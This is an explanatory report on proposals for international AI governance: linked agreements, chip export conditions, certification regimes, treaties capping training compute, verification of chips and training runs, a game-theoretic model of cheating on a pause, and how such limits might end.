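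The United Kingdom has chosen the G20 instead. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency. The plan, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. DCNews reported that Støre said in September he hoped the British presidency would take up the subject. He thought the G7 and G20 were more focused than the United Nations.

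The compact would bring several of the Call's demands into the forum that produced the Carolina Principles. Because the members would be much the same as in 2026, it would be a better test of how far stronger demands reduce support, although the sponsor will have changed. The United States could still insist on weaker wording or block consensus. Britain could then drop the independent checks to keep every member's support, or go outside the G20's usual procedure and publish a stronger text with fewer supporters.

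Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI. That could help Britain avoid rules that clash with those of other countries, but slow G20 negotiations could then delay binding rules at home.

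## Proposals for several linked AI agreements

By late 2026 governments had created a human rights convention, a testing network, a chip supply group and several declarations on AI. Their memberships overlapped, and no single body had authority over them all. Researchers call such a set of agreements a regime complex. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being and asked whether one central institution would work better. Other researchers have since designed AI rules and institutions that would reinforce one another, often by making access to trade or chips depend on following safety rules.

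### One treaty or several

A central institution can have more influence than many small ones. Cihon and colleagues cite the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Environmental policy has no central institution, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate, until governments adopted the Kigali Amendment.

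AI agreements could conflict in a similar way. One treaty might promise every country access to the most advanced models, while another might require governments to withhold models that fail safety tests. A state that belonged to both would need to know which rule takes priority, and a common institution could decide. Rules on chip exports and rules on AI in welfare offices hardly affect each other, so governments would gain much less by negotiating them together.

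Separate agreements also cost more to run, because each has its own meetings, reports and staff. Hundreds of environmental agreements have produced what lawyers call treaty congestion, which makes it hard for poorer states to participate fully. In AI, the separate bodies would compete for the same few technical experts.

The main opposing argument is that talks among many states are slow. Cihon and colleagues note that in 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of parties, since the later talks also covered services and intellectual property. But a few states have far more at stake in AI, and know far more about it, than the rest, and Cihon and colleagues expect either imbalance to make talks on a new technology especially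 slow.

A company or government that gains too much influence over a central institution gains influence over every subject it covers, and a public failure of the institution could discredit later attempts. Dividing the work among several institutions only partly reduces these risks, because powerful governments and companies can afford to send people to every meeting while small states cannot.

A single treaty may also have to suit its most reluctant member. Negotiators weakened every party's obligations under the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later withdrew anyway. With several agreements, a reluctant power could join those it finds acceptable without weakening the others.

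The corresponding risk is forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from a UN trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, despite poorer countries' protests. The United States has led most of the successful attempts, but weaker players sometimes benefit too. Campaigners against landmines, for example, got their ban by leaving a slow forum for a new one.

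Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of an institution matter more than whether it is central, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than none. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, are more definite. They argue against a series of treaties that each cover one issue and have no process for adding more. They prefer a framework convention, but warn that many such conventions have been ineffective. They therefore propose a hybrid that covers a wide range of AI issues and sets specific duties from the start on the issues where states already agree.

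Of the ozone treaties, the Montreal Protocol attracted members faster than the vaguer Vienna Convention, which supports the idea of starting with some firm duties. But the duties states already agree on may be the ones that change their behaviour least, so a hybrid convention could end up with firm rules on easy matters and vague ones on frontier training.

NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), written for a new UN forum, recommends one framework instrument with annexes to bring scattered initiatives together. An annex is usually part of the treaty, so a state that joins the treaty accepts the annex too, whereas a state can usually join a framework convention without joining its protocols. Annexes could therefore prevent the patchy membership seen in the European air pollution protocols, but they would again give a reluctant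 state a reason to weaken the whole text.

### Chips for certified states

Belfield proposes four institutions that could start separately and later support one another. States would regulate their largest training runs, and an international AI agency would check those rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would restrict chip exports to states that failed the check, and the United States and its allies would develop frontier models together. The agency and the chip agreement borrow from the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

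| Institution | Phases |
|---|---|
| National rules | 1. Risk assessments before large training runs; 2. better security; 3. data centre reports and audits; 4. approval before release |
| International AI agency | 1. First tests of frontier models; 2. closer work between national institutes; 3. common safeguards; 4. checks on compliance; 5. trial inspections of data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | 1. Registry of advanced chips; 2. records of each chip's holder, with random audits; 3. security features on chips; 4. no advanced chips for states outside the agency's safeguards |
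| Allied project | 1. Agreement on a pilot; 2. a first frontier model; 3. larger investments; 4. absorption of other projects; 5. agreements with rivals |

Suppose a company in a member state plans a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold Belfield treats as the emerging standard. The company gives its government a risk assessment, and the government might refuse permission. During training, auditors can send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that does not respond in time may be running an undeclared training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. After training, independent testers examine the model, and the regulator can demand more tests or safeguards before release.

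The international agency then checks whether the state applies rules like these properly. If the state does not, members of the chip agreement stop selling it large quantities of the newest chips until it complies. The restriction would affect few buyers of ordinary electronics, because these chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, by Belfield's estimate.

To enforce this, exporters need to know where chips go. Belfield suggests that reports from six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, would be enough to start a chip registry. Later chips could show roughly where they are by how quickly they respond to a signal, since a chip smuggled far away would respond slightly late. Other features could limit how many chips work together, or make a chip stop working unless it regularly receives a signed permission.

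The chip agreement would link chips to safety only in its last phase. Until then, it would mainly strengthen American export controls, and a state would not get more chips by accepting safety rules. The order makes sense, because exporters cannot fairly punish a state for failing to meet a standard that does not exist yet. But the main reason to join would come only at the end of a process that Belfield thinks may take years or decades.

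So far, the testing network has roughly reached the agency's second phase, but its members have not agreed on what counts as a safe result. National rules have moved backwards in one important respect, because President Trump revoked the executive order on which Belfield based much of the American part of the plan.

Belfield suggests a second link, under which a state might have to join the chip agreement before it could take part in the allied project. An ally that wanted access to the project's models would then have to accept the agency's safeguards, which come with the chip agreement. This could be a strong incentive, because a frontier training run in 2030 might need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, more than most allies could afford alone.

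Allies would get limited influence in return. Belfield expects the United States to make most decisions and consult the others. The project might eventually get the newest chips first, or be their only buyer, which could leave one leading project instead of perhaps four. Belfield argues that this would reduce pressure to neglect safety, but accepts that it would also concentrate power and could discourage new approaches.

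Belfield raises three objections to the chip agreement. First, the agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to build rival chip industries, though existing export controls already do that. Second, it would divide states into those allowed to have the technology and those that are not, which could anger large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Third, China might see it as hostile. Belfield replies that the agreement would offer China a way to get advanced chips, which the present controls simply deny it.

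That last reply conflicts with another part of the plan. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because of fears of espionage. China could not earn certification from an agency that would not assess it. The chip link could therefore influence the Emirates but would do little to change Chinese behaviour unless the agency also assessed non-members on the same terms.

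### Trade limits on uncertified jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that certifies jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. Governments would agree on minimum standards and write them into national law, and national regulators would apply them to companies. The organization would then judge whether each country's laws and regulators were good enough. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions.

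Aviation works in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national safety regulators but cannot ground an airline. The United States can bar a country's airlines if its regulator does not meet the international standards, and China and the EU have related rules. A country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to regulate them properly.

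Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of licence as an example of AI standards. Developers would need one for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, companies would need another to use more than a set amount of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third. A licensed data centre could not rent its chips to an unlicensed developer. If certification required all three kinds of licensing, a government that accepted the rules on releasing models but refused those on data centres would not be certified.

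Having national regulators inspect companies would help protect commercial secrets from foreign governments. Poorer states could ask the organization to monitor companies for them, which would make joining cheaper. But the arrangement relies on each government to police companies whose success it may badly want. The proposal also excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a project under military control. Trager and colleagues start with civilian AI because companies lead frontier development and limits on military AI would take longer to negotiate.

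In a stricter version, a state would keep its certificate only if it restricted trade with uncertified states. Punishing a violator normally takes effort, so each government would prefer to leave it to others. Here, national law would already contain the trade restrictions, and a government that didn't want to impose them would have to change the law and risk its own certificate.

The same rule could make the agreement collapse quickly. Suppose a country does half of its AI trade with one large market and half with the other members, and following the standards costs it 5% of that trade. If the large market leaves, the country has to choose which half to keep. Siding with the large market also saves the 5%, so the country leaves too, and the remaining members have less to offer everyone else. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could start such a cascade.

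Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start a group whose trade rules would push others to join. In the invented example, however, a country gains by joining only when members account for more than 52.5% of its AI trade, so a small group of founders would probably have to start with weaker restrictions or add other benefits.

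This is a serious obstacle for any coalition of middle powers that excludes the United States. If such a coalition refused to import uncertified AI, it would lose access to many of the best models, and its own companies might suffer more than American ones. Its strength is in what it can supply for AI development. Belfield imagines American allies combining Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence, so Belfield sees this mainly as a way for allies to bargain for a place in an American-led project.

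Import bans on goods made with AI would also be hard to enforce, as would a ban on goods made with CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol's members never adopted. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on selling direct access to uncertified models seems more practical than a ban on everything made using them.

### A framework convention with nine protocols

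*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader convention that would set common aims and a process for writing protocols. It lists nine possible protocols, of which three concern the benefits of AI, four its risks and two how governments make decisions about it. The last column of the table sorts them by the three subjects of most AI proposals, based mainly on the protocols' titles.

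| Protocol | Purpose | Closest subject |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Benefits | Deployment |
| Global public goods | Benefits | Deployment |
| Benefit sharing | Benefits | None, as it mainly concerns income |
| Public safety | Risks | Compute, evaluation and deployment |
| Concentration | Risks | Compute and deployment |
| Manipulation | Risks | Deployment |
| Military | Risks | Deployment |
| Legitimate and effective decisions | Decisions | None |
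| Global dialogue and reflection | Decisions | None |

Under the proposal, governments would adopt the public safety protocol first, or among the first. It could divide AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and developers of higher-risk systems would need licences based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory would be allowed to build very high-risk systems. Governments would prohibit the most dangerous systems until researchers had found adequate safety measures.

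Several institutions would run this protocol. A council would make political decisions with advice from a scientific commission, and an agency would set standards and check compliance. The protocol would also include a way to settle disputes. A core group could adopt it first, but it is meant to apply to every country eventually.

Scholefield and colleagues note that most proposals rely on a compute threshold, while Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their levels by risk. Governments care about risk itself, but they would need reliable tests to measure it. A compute threshold is cruder, but officials can apply it before a model exists.

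Of the nine protocols, only the one on public safety would cover evaluation, and it would also contain most of the limits on frontier development. A government could join the convention and the protocols on access and public goods but refuse the public safety protocol, which would constrain its developers. Many members of the European air pollution convention made similar choices.

Governments could respond by reserving some benefits for states that accept the safety protocol, but that would hurt some of the countries the convention is meant to help. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. Withholding AI tools from an African country with no frontier developer would barely improve safety. A place in the joint laboratory would be a better reward to withhold, because it matters most to countries that want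 to develop advanced models.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that promises to share AI profits are easier to obtain before anyone has earned them. One existing idea is for companies to promise to donate profits above a very high level, such as 1% of the world economy. But once governments have promised to share benefits unconditionally, they can no longer offer them as a reward for joining a safety protocol, so any condition would have to be in the first promise.

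### Five kinds of link

The loosest way to link agreements is to share a definition, such as a compute threshold. Proposals differ on this threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Belfield. It would have needed a licence under the example standards of Trager and colleagues but would have been below Belfield's threshold. If two agreements used the same threshold, a state that had joined one would already collect much of the information it needed for the other. This would make the second agreement easier to join but would not penalise states that stay out. If better algorithms made a shared threshold useless, it would be useless in every agreement at once.

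Agreements can also share an institution, such as an agency that inspects data centres for both a chip agreement and a testing agreement. A government that has already admitted the inspectors gives up little more secrecy by joining the second agreement. But a dispute under one agreement can stop the inspections that both depend on, and a state that suspects the inspectors of spying would have a reason to refuse both.

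Conditional benefits give outsiders a stronger reason to join. The main benefit in Belfield's design is chips, and in Trager and colleagues' design it is access to markets and technology. The incentive is strongest for states that need the benefit and cannot get it elsewhere, and weakest for those that produce it themselves. The incentive also depends on suppliers keeping to the condition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for India showed that a large customer with a powerful backer can get the benefit without accepting the main duty.

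Governments could also make several agreements enter into force together. A state that wanted chips but disliked testing could not then bring the chip agreement into force while delaying the testing agreement. A government worried about safety could accept freer trade in chips, knowing that testing would start on the same day. However, the slowest agreement would delay the rest. If each of three agreements had an independent 80% chance of meeting its conditions within five years, the chance of all three meeting them would be only about 51%. Belfield's phases avoid this problem by letting each institution start when it is ready, but they leave a long period without the link.

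The last kind of link is a penalty across agreements, in which a state that breaks one agreement loses rights under another. Unlike a conditional benefit, it applies to states that have already joined. A testing agreement especially needs this penalty because members cannot usefully respond to cheating by cheating themselves, but they could delay the violator's next delivery of chips.

Such penalties could deter cheating but also discourage states from joining. A government may accept inspections and still fear that rivals will use a minor dispute over testing to cut off its chips. Members might also hesitate to impose a penalty that costs their own companies sales. A scale of penalties set in advance, under which late reports lead to a warning and only a hidden training run leads to a long suspension, would help with the fear of being cut off over a minor dispute. It would do less about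 members' reluctance to impose penalties, because punishing the most serious violations would still cost their companies the most sales.

### How far the evidence supports linkage

Trager and colleagues argue for trade restrictions by citing a review of treaty effects by Hoffman and colleagues, which they take to show that agreements with enforcement tied to trade and finance are the most likely to work. That reading goes somewhat too far, because the success of trade treaties does not show that adding a trade ban to a safety treaty would work. The review's support for enforcement in other fields is more relevant, though it is not specific to trade penalties.

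Aviation and shipping show that links of this kind can operate for a long time. A ship from a country that follows the International Maritime Organization's rules can face costly inspections and delays if it has dealt with ports in a country that does not. This gives a non-compliant country's trading partners a reason to put pressure on it.

But states have little to gain from unsafe airlines or ports, while a state that neglects AI safety might get ahead of its rivals. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have similar interests in aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI differ more, so the proposal leaves open whether the new organization should belong to the United Nations.

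The ozone and nuclear cases are closer to what AI agreements would need, because they involved states that were reluctant to join. The ozone fund probably helped bring in China and India, but the nuclear suppliers' strictest condition came too late to explain why most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In both cases, the benefits probably most influenced states that needed them and did not have to give up a major advantage.

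If AI followed this pattern, access to chips would attract many importing countries but would do much less to persuade the United States, which leads in designing chips and training models. China needs foreign chips more, but American officials may not want to sell chips to China on any terms. The proposals would therefore work best on states that do little frontier training.

The two leading powers might care more about information, since each worries about what the other is developing in secret. In the last phase of Belfield's allied project, the participants could give a rival edited versions of their risk assessments and test results, and might later allow inspections. They could offer this information in exchange for equivalent access to the rival's projects. Neither side would have to supply the other with chips, but the link would work only if each could check that the other's information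 was true.

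## Proposals for strict limits on AI training

The United States and China would have to check each other even more closely if they agreed to limit the size of the models their developers may train. Researchers have drafted several treaties with such limits, most of which measure size by training compute.

### Thresholds in published proposals

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets the lowest threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found in their review. Its preamble describes the risks from AI as at least as severe as those from nuclear war. The thresholds in Tolga Bilge's draft treaty and a plan by the campaign group PauseAI start higher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains an especially detailed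 draft with three thresholds. A shorter version of the report appeared in 2026.

| Training compute above | Proposal | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | International regulation |
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Approval by inspectors, who can then monitor the run |
| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | A ban, if the run is further training of an existing model |
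| 10²³ FLOP | Bilge | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Trager and colleagues | The developer needs a licence |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Miotti and Wasil, in a companion paper | Only an international consortium may develop the model |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | A ban on new models, with a few exceptions |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI | Test results decide whether development or release may continue |
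| 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Bilge | An unconditional ban |

Proposals with the same compute threshold can differ in strictness. At 10²⁴ FLOP, one would require a licence and another would ban the model. The thresholds for bans are also low by recent standards. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

### How better algorithms change a fixed threshold

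A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and on this trend a developer could match it with less than 10²⁴ FLOP three years after its release. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have stopped GPT-4 in 2023, would therefore permit an equally capable model in 2026.

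To keep blocking the same models, governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. They would also have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Progress in reducing training compute is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as much as nearly two years of average progress.

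The same threshold becomes stricter when compared with the training runs developers would otherwise carry out. The largest runs have grown by a factor of four to five each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that growth would have continued without a limit, a limit set at half the size of today's largest run would, after two years, be between 1/32 and 1/50 of the size the largest run would have reached. Developers would therefore press governments to raise the limit during the same period in which safety required lowering it.

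Miotti and Wasil want members to review the threshold at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that improves algorithms.

### A ban led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think learning to build it safely could take decades. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states might join later, and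 a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections.

An American company that wanted to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have to give the technical body its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute before training. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the company used only approved techniques, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. During training, the technical body could examine the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. To use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would have to qualify for an exception, such as those for medical technology and self-driving cars.

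The draft also requires states to register their chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips has to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Those chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary, and list the type, number and location of the chips. After that, they must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies can keep ownership of their chips. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.

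The limits on research go further than those in the other proposals. They would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models and on more efficient AI chips, since either would let developers do more within the compute limit. Inspectors could interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them.

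Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, which gives other states a reason to join. Non-members could still rent chips in member states, under monitoring. Members would need the Council's approval to sell chipmaking equipment even to each other, because a state could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and leave. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for Taiwan modelled on its nuclear one. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

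According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, limited cyber or military attacks if a state or company tried to build superintelligence. This could discourage states from joining. Scher and colleagues point out that chips are easier to disable when they are gathered in declared facilities, so a state that registers its data centres also gives its rivals a list of targets. Fear of attack has already made states resist nuclear inspections.

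Another weakness is that the Council decides by consensus, even on whether to inspect a suspicious site at short notice or declare a violation. As long as the United States and China are its only members, each can block an inspection of its own sites. Both would also gather their own intelligence, so cheating might still be discovered, but the agreement's formal procedures would work much better against smaller states than against the two that matter most.

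Scher and colleagues put all their proposed provisions in one text for illustration, but they expect governments to divide them among several agreements, as governments did with nuclear weapons. An agreement on chip registration would be a sensible first one, because later checks on training depend on knowing where the chips are.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would have major drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and data centres.

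### Safety institutes with the power to pause development

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less restrictive treaty, under which developers could train models of any size as long as auditors judged the risks acceptable. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as needed. They would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure that development paused.

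Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models and would not exempt even an international laboratory.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Compute, with bans above set levels | Risk, as judged by safety institutes |
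| When a model is stopped | Usually before training | During development, after a bad test result |
| Who decides | The technical body, under American and Chinese vetoes | Safety institutes, with states enforcing the decision |
| Research | Some banned or monitored | No restrictions |

States would probably join the second treaty more readily, because it bans no model in advance. It would also allow large models that turn out to be harmless. But it depends heavily on tests that cannot yet show a model to be safe. Scholefield and colleagues would therefore let the institutes ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. This moves part of the burden of proof to the developer, though the institute still has to judge the argument.

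The institutes may not be independent enough to order a pause. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect institutes to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so other states would have to trust the results. An American institute could face strong pressure not to stop a leading American company while a Chinese rival continued. China has no official national institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work.

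### What inspectors could verify now

Both treaties need ways to check where chips are and what they are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they needed one very soon. But most of the technical methods it reviews still require years of development.

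| Task | Possible now or with small changes | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Inspectors count them and install cameras, and governments track sales | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Rule out large training runs | Inspectors keep chips switched off, or limit the connections between them | Tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, and a data centre both sides trust for repeating samples of the work |
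| Confirm test results | Inspectors interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Secure hardware that proves testers received the right model, and more reliable tests |
| Monitor how people use models | Companies screen for some dangerous requests | Dependable monitoring of every copy of a model |

Inspectors who lack the technology to tell from outside what a data centre is computing can often find out by going in. The methods available now are therefore the most intrusive, and governments are least likely to accept them at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues would allow more automatic checks and less access for foreign inspectors at such sites, though they admit other members might find this unfair.

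Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing chip security mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years. In 2025, they saw no significant progress since that estimate. Once the mechanisms are developed, they think governments could add them to existing chips in one or two years. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, or owners would have to switch the chips off.

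Verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues relied on the judgement that models of August 2025 were not clearly able to speed up the development of superintelligence. Models have improved a lot since, so an agreement made now would probably also have to monitor their use, for which the methods are less mature than those for monitoring training.

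### A model of how long a pause could last

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, has proposed Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only at audited sites. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests whether two rivals would keep to a pause like this.

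In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. These 12 months are the response window, the time the leader has to discover the secret programme and restart its own.

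Each country gets 2.5 units if both pause and 1 unit if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 units if the other country does not find out in time. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts and both get 1 unit.

Monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that it finds nothing during a window of w months is e^(−mw). A cheater therefore expects 1 unit plus an extra 2.2 units multiplied by that chance. Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 units more than racing, so cheating does not pay if

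2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, which means m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

ξ (xi) measures how tempting it is to cheat. The number of findings needed each month, m, is at least 0.383 divided by the length of the window in months, so a shorter window requires more frequent findings. Monitoring costs each country 27m units, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 units it gains by pausing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

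The window shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that companies keep installing chips and that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Monitoring cost to each country | Gain left after monitoring |
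|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Cooperation can last through month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this, a pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. They would then pay for more monitoring, and cooperation could last through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to at least month 31.8. The model doesn't apply after that, because the example assumes a 36-month pause and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. Doubling the cost instead means the countries never agree to pause.

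These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the results. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation lasts only through month 10.9. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline cost. The model leaves out false alarms and the military risk of revealing secrets to inspectors. Even when cooperation is possible, both countries might race because each expects the other to.

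The way the window shrinks is more useful than the dates. Plan A's pause lasts five years, so its inspections would probably have to improve during that time. Slowing the growth of compute would also help, because that growth shortens the window. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the Council limit yearly chip production, which could make a long pause easier to sustain than in Gan's example.

Deterrence also leaves a serious risk that a government will cheat anyway and succeed. In the model, monitoring that catches only 32% of secret programmes is enough to make cheating unattractive on average at the start of the pause, but the other 68% would succeed. Countries that feared a single secret programme could cause a catastrophe would want far more monitoring than that.

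### How the limits would end

A state that accepts a limit on AI will want to know how long the limit lasts. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none includes specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Some had a fixed duration, such as 15 years for the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Mostly, the treaties set out how a single member can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

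Finke recommends a five-year limit. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice.

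Ideally, the limit would end once there was evidence that developers could safely train larger models, but experts don't agree on what that evidence would be. A fixed period avoids this problem. Its end date is easy to check but doesn't show whether larger models would be safe. A period without serious AI accidents would be weak evidence that they would be, since it would mostly concern the smaller models that the agreement allowed. Companies that expected the limit to end could also prepare to expand as soon as it did.

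Scher and colleagues would keep their restrictions until certain conditions were met. They suggest requiring a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, years of successful research supporting that consensus, and strong protection against misuse. The restrictions would therefore not end just because a set date had arrived. But a government that doubts the danger may see them as a permanent ban, especially if another member can always deny that the conditions have been met.

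A clause that allows easier withdrawal makes joining less risky for a government whose view of AI may soon change. Finke expects states to prefer agreements with a plausible way out, and thinks they are more likely to violate one that leaves them too little freedom. But such a clause also makes the agreement less reliable for the other members. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002 after deciding that it needed those defences. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

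Scher and colleagues' draft makes leaving much harder. According to MIRI, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the other members make sure it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. This would reassure the remaining members, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to agree to give up that capacity in order to leave.

A renewable term seems more realistic for two rivals. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term, which the two countries extended by five years just before it ran out. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. A renewable term may help rivals reach an agreement, but it also gives them a regular chance to let the limits lapse.

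### Objections to strict limits

Much of the case for a ban depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they argue that governments act on far smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Engineers can partly calculate the risk of a reactor accident from tests and past failures, but these AI estimates are judgements about something that has never happened. A government that thought the risk was 0.1% could reasonably prefer Scholefield and colleagues' audits to a ban.

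Another objection is that the two governments that would have to lead the agreement do not want it. Scher and colleagues agree, but expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and suggest smaller steps until then. Under MIRI's plan, the two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then set up communication channels and announce large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States announced in September 2026 resemble the early steps, although neither country has promised to limit training.

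Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until the danger is clearer, because developers cannot predict when a model will become dangerous, and controls on training come too late once a dangerous model exists. Waiting would also let more chips spread around the world, making them harder to track. These are good reasons to build a chip register early, but they do not justify any particular training limit.

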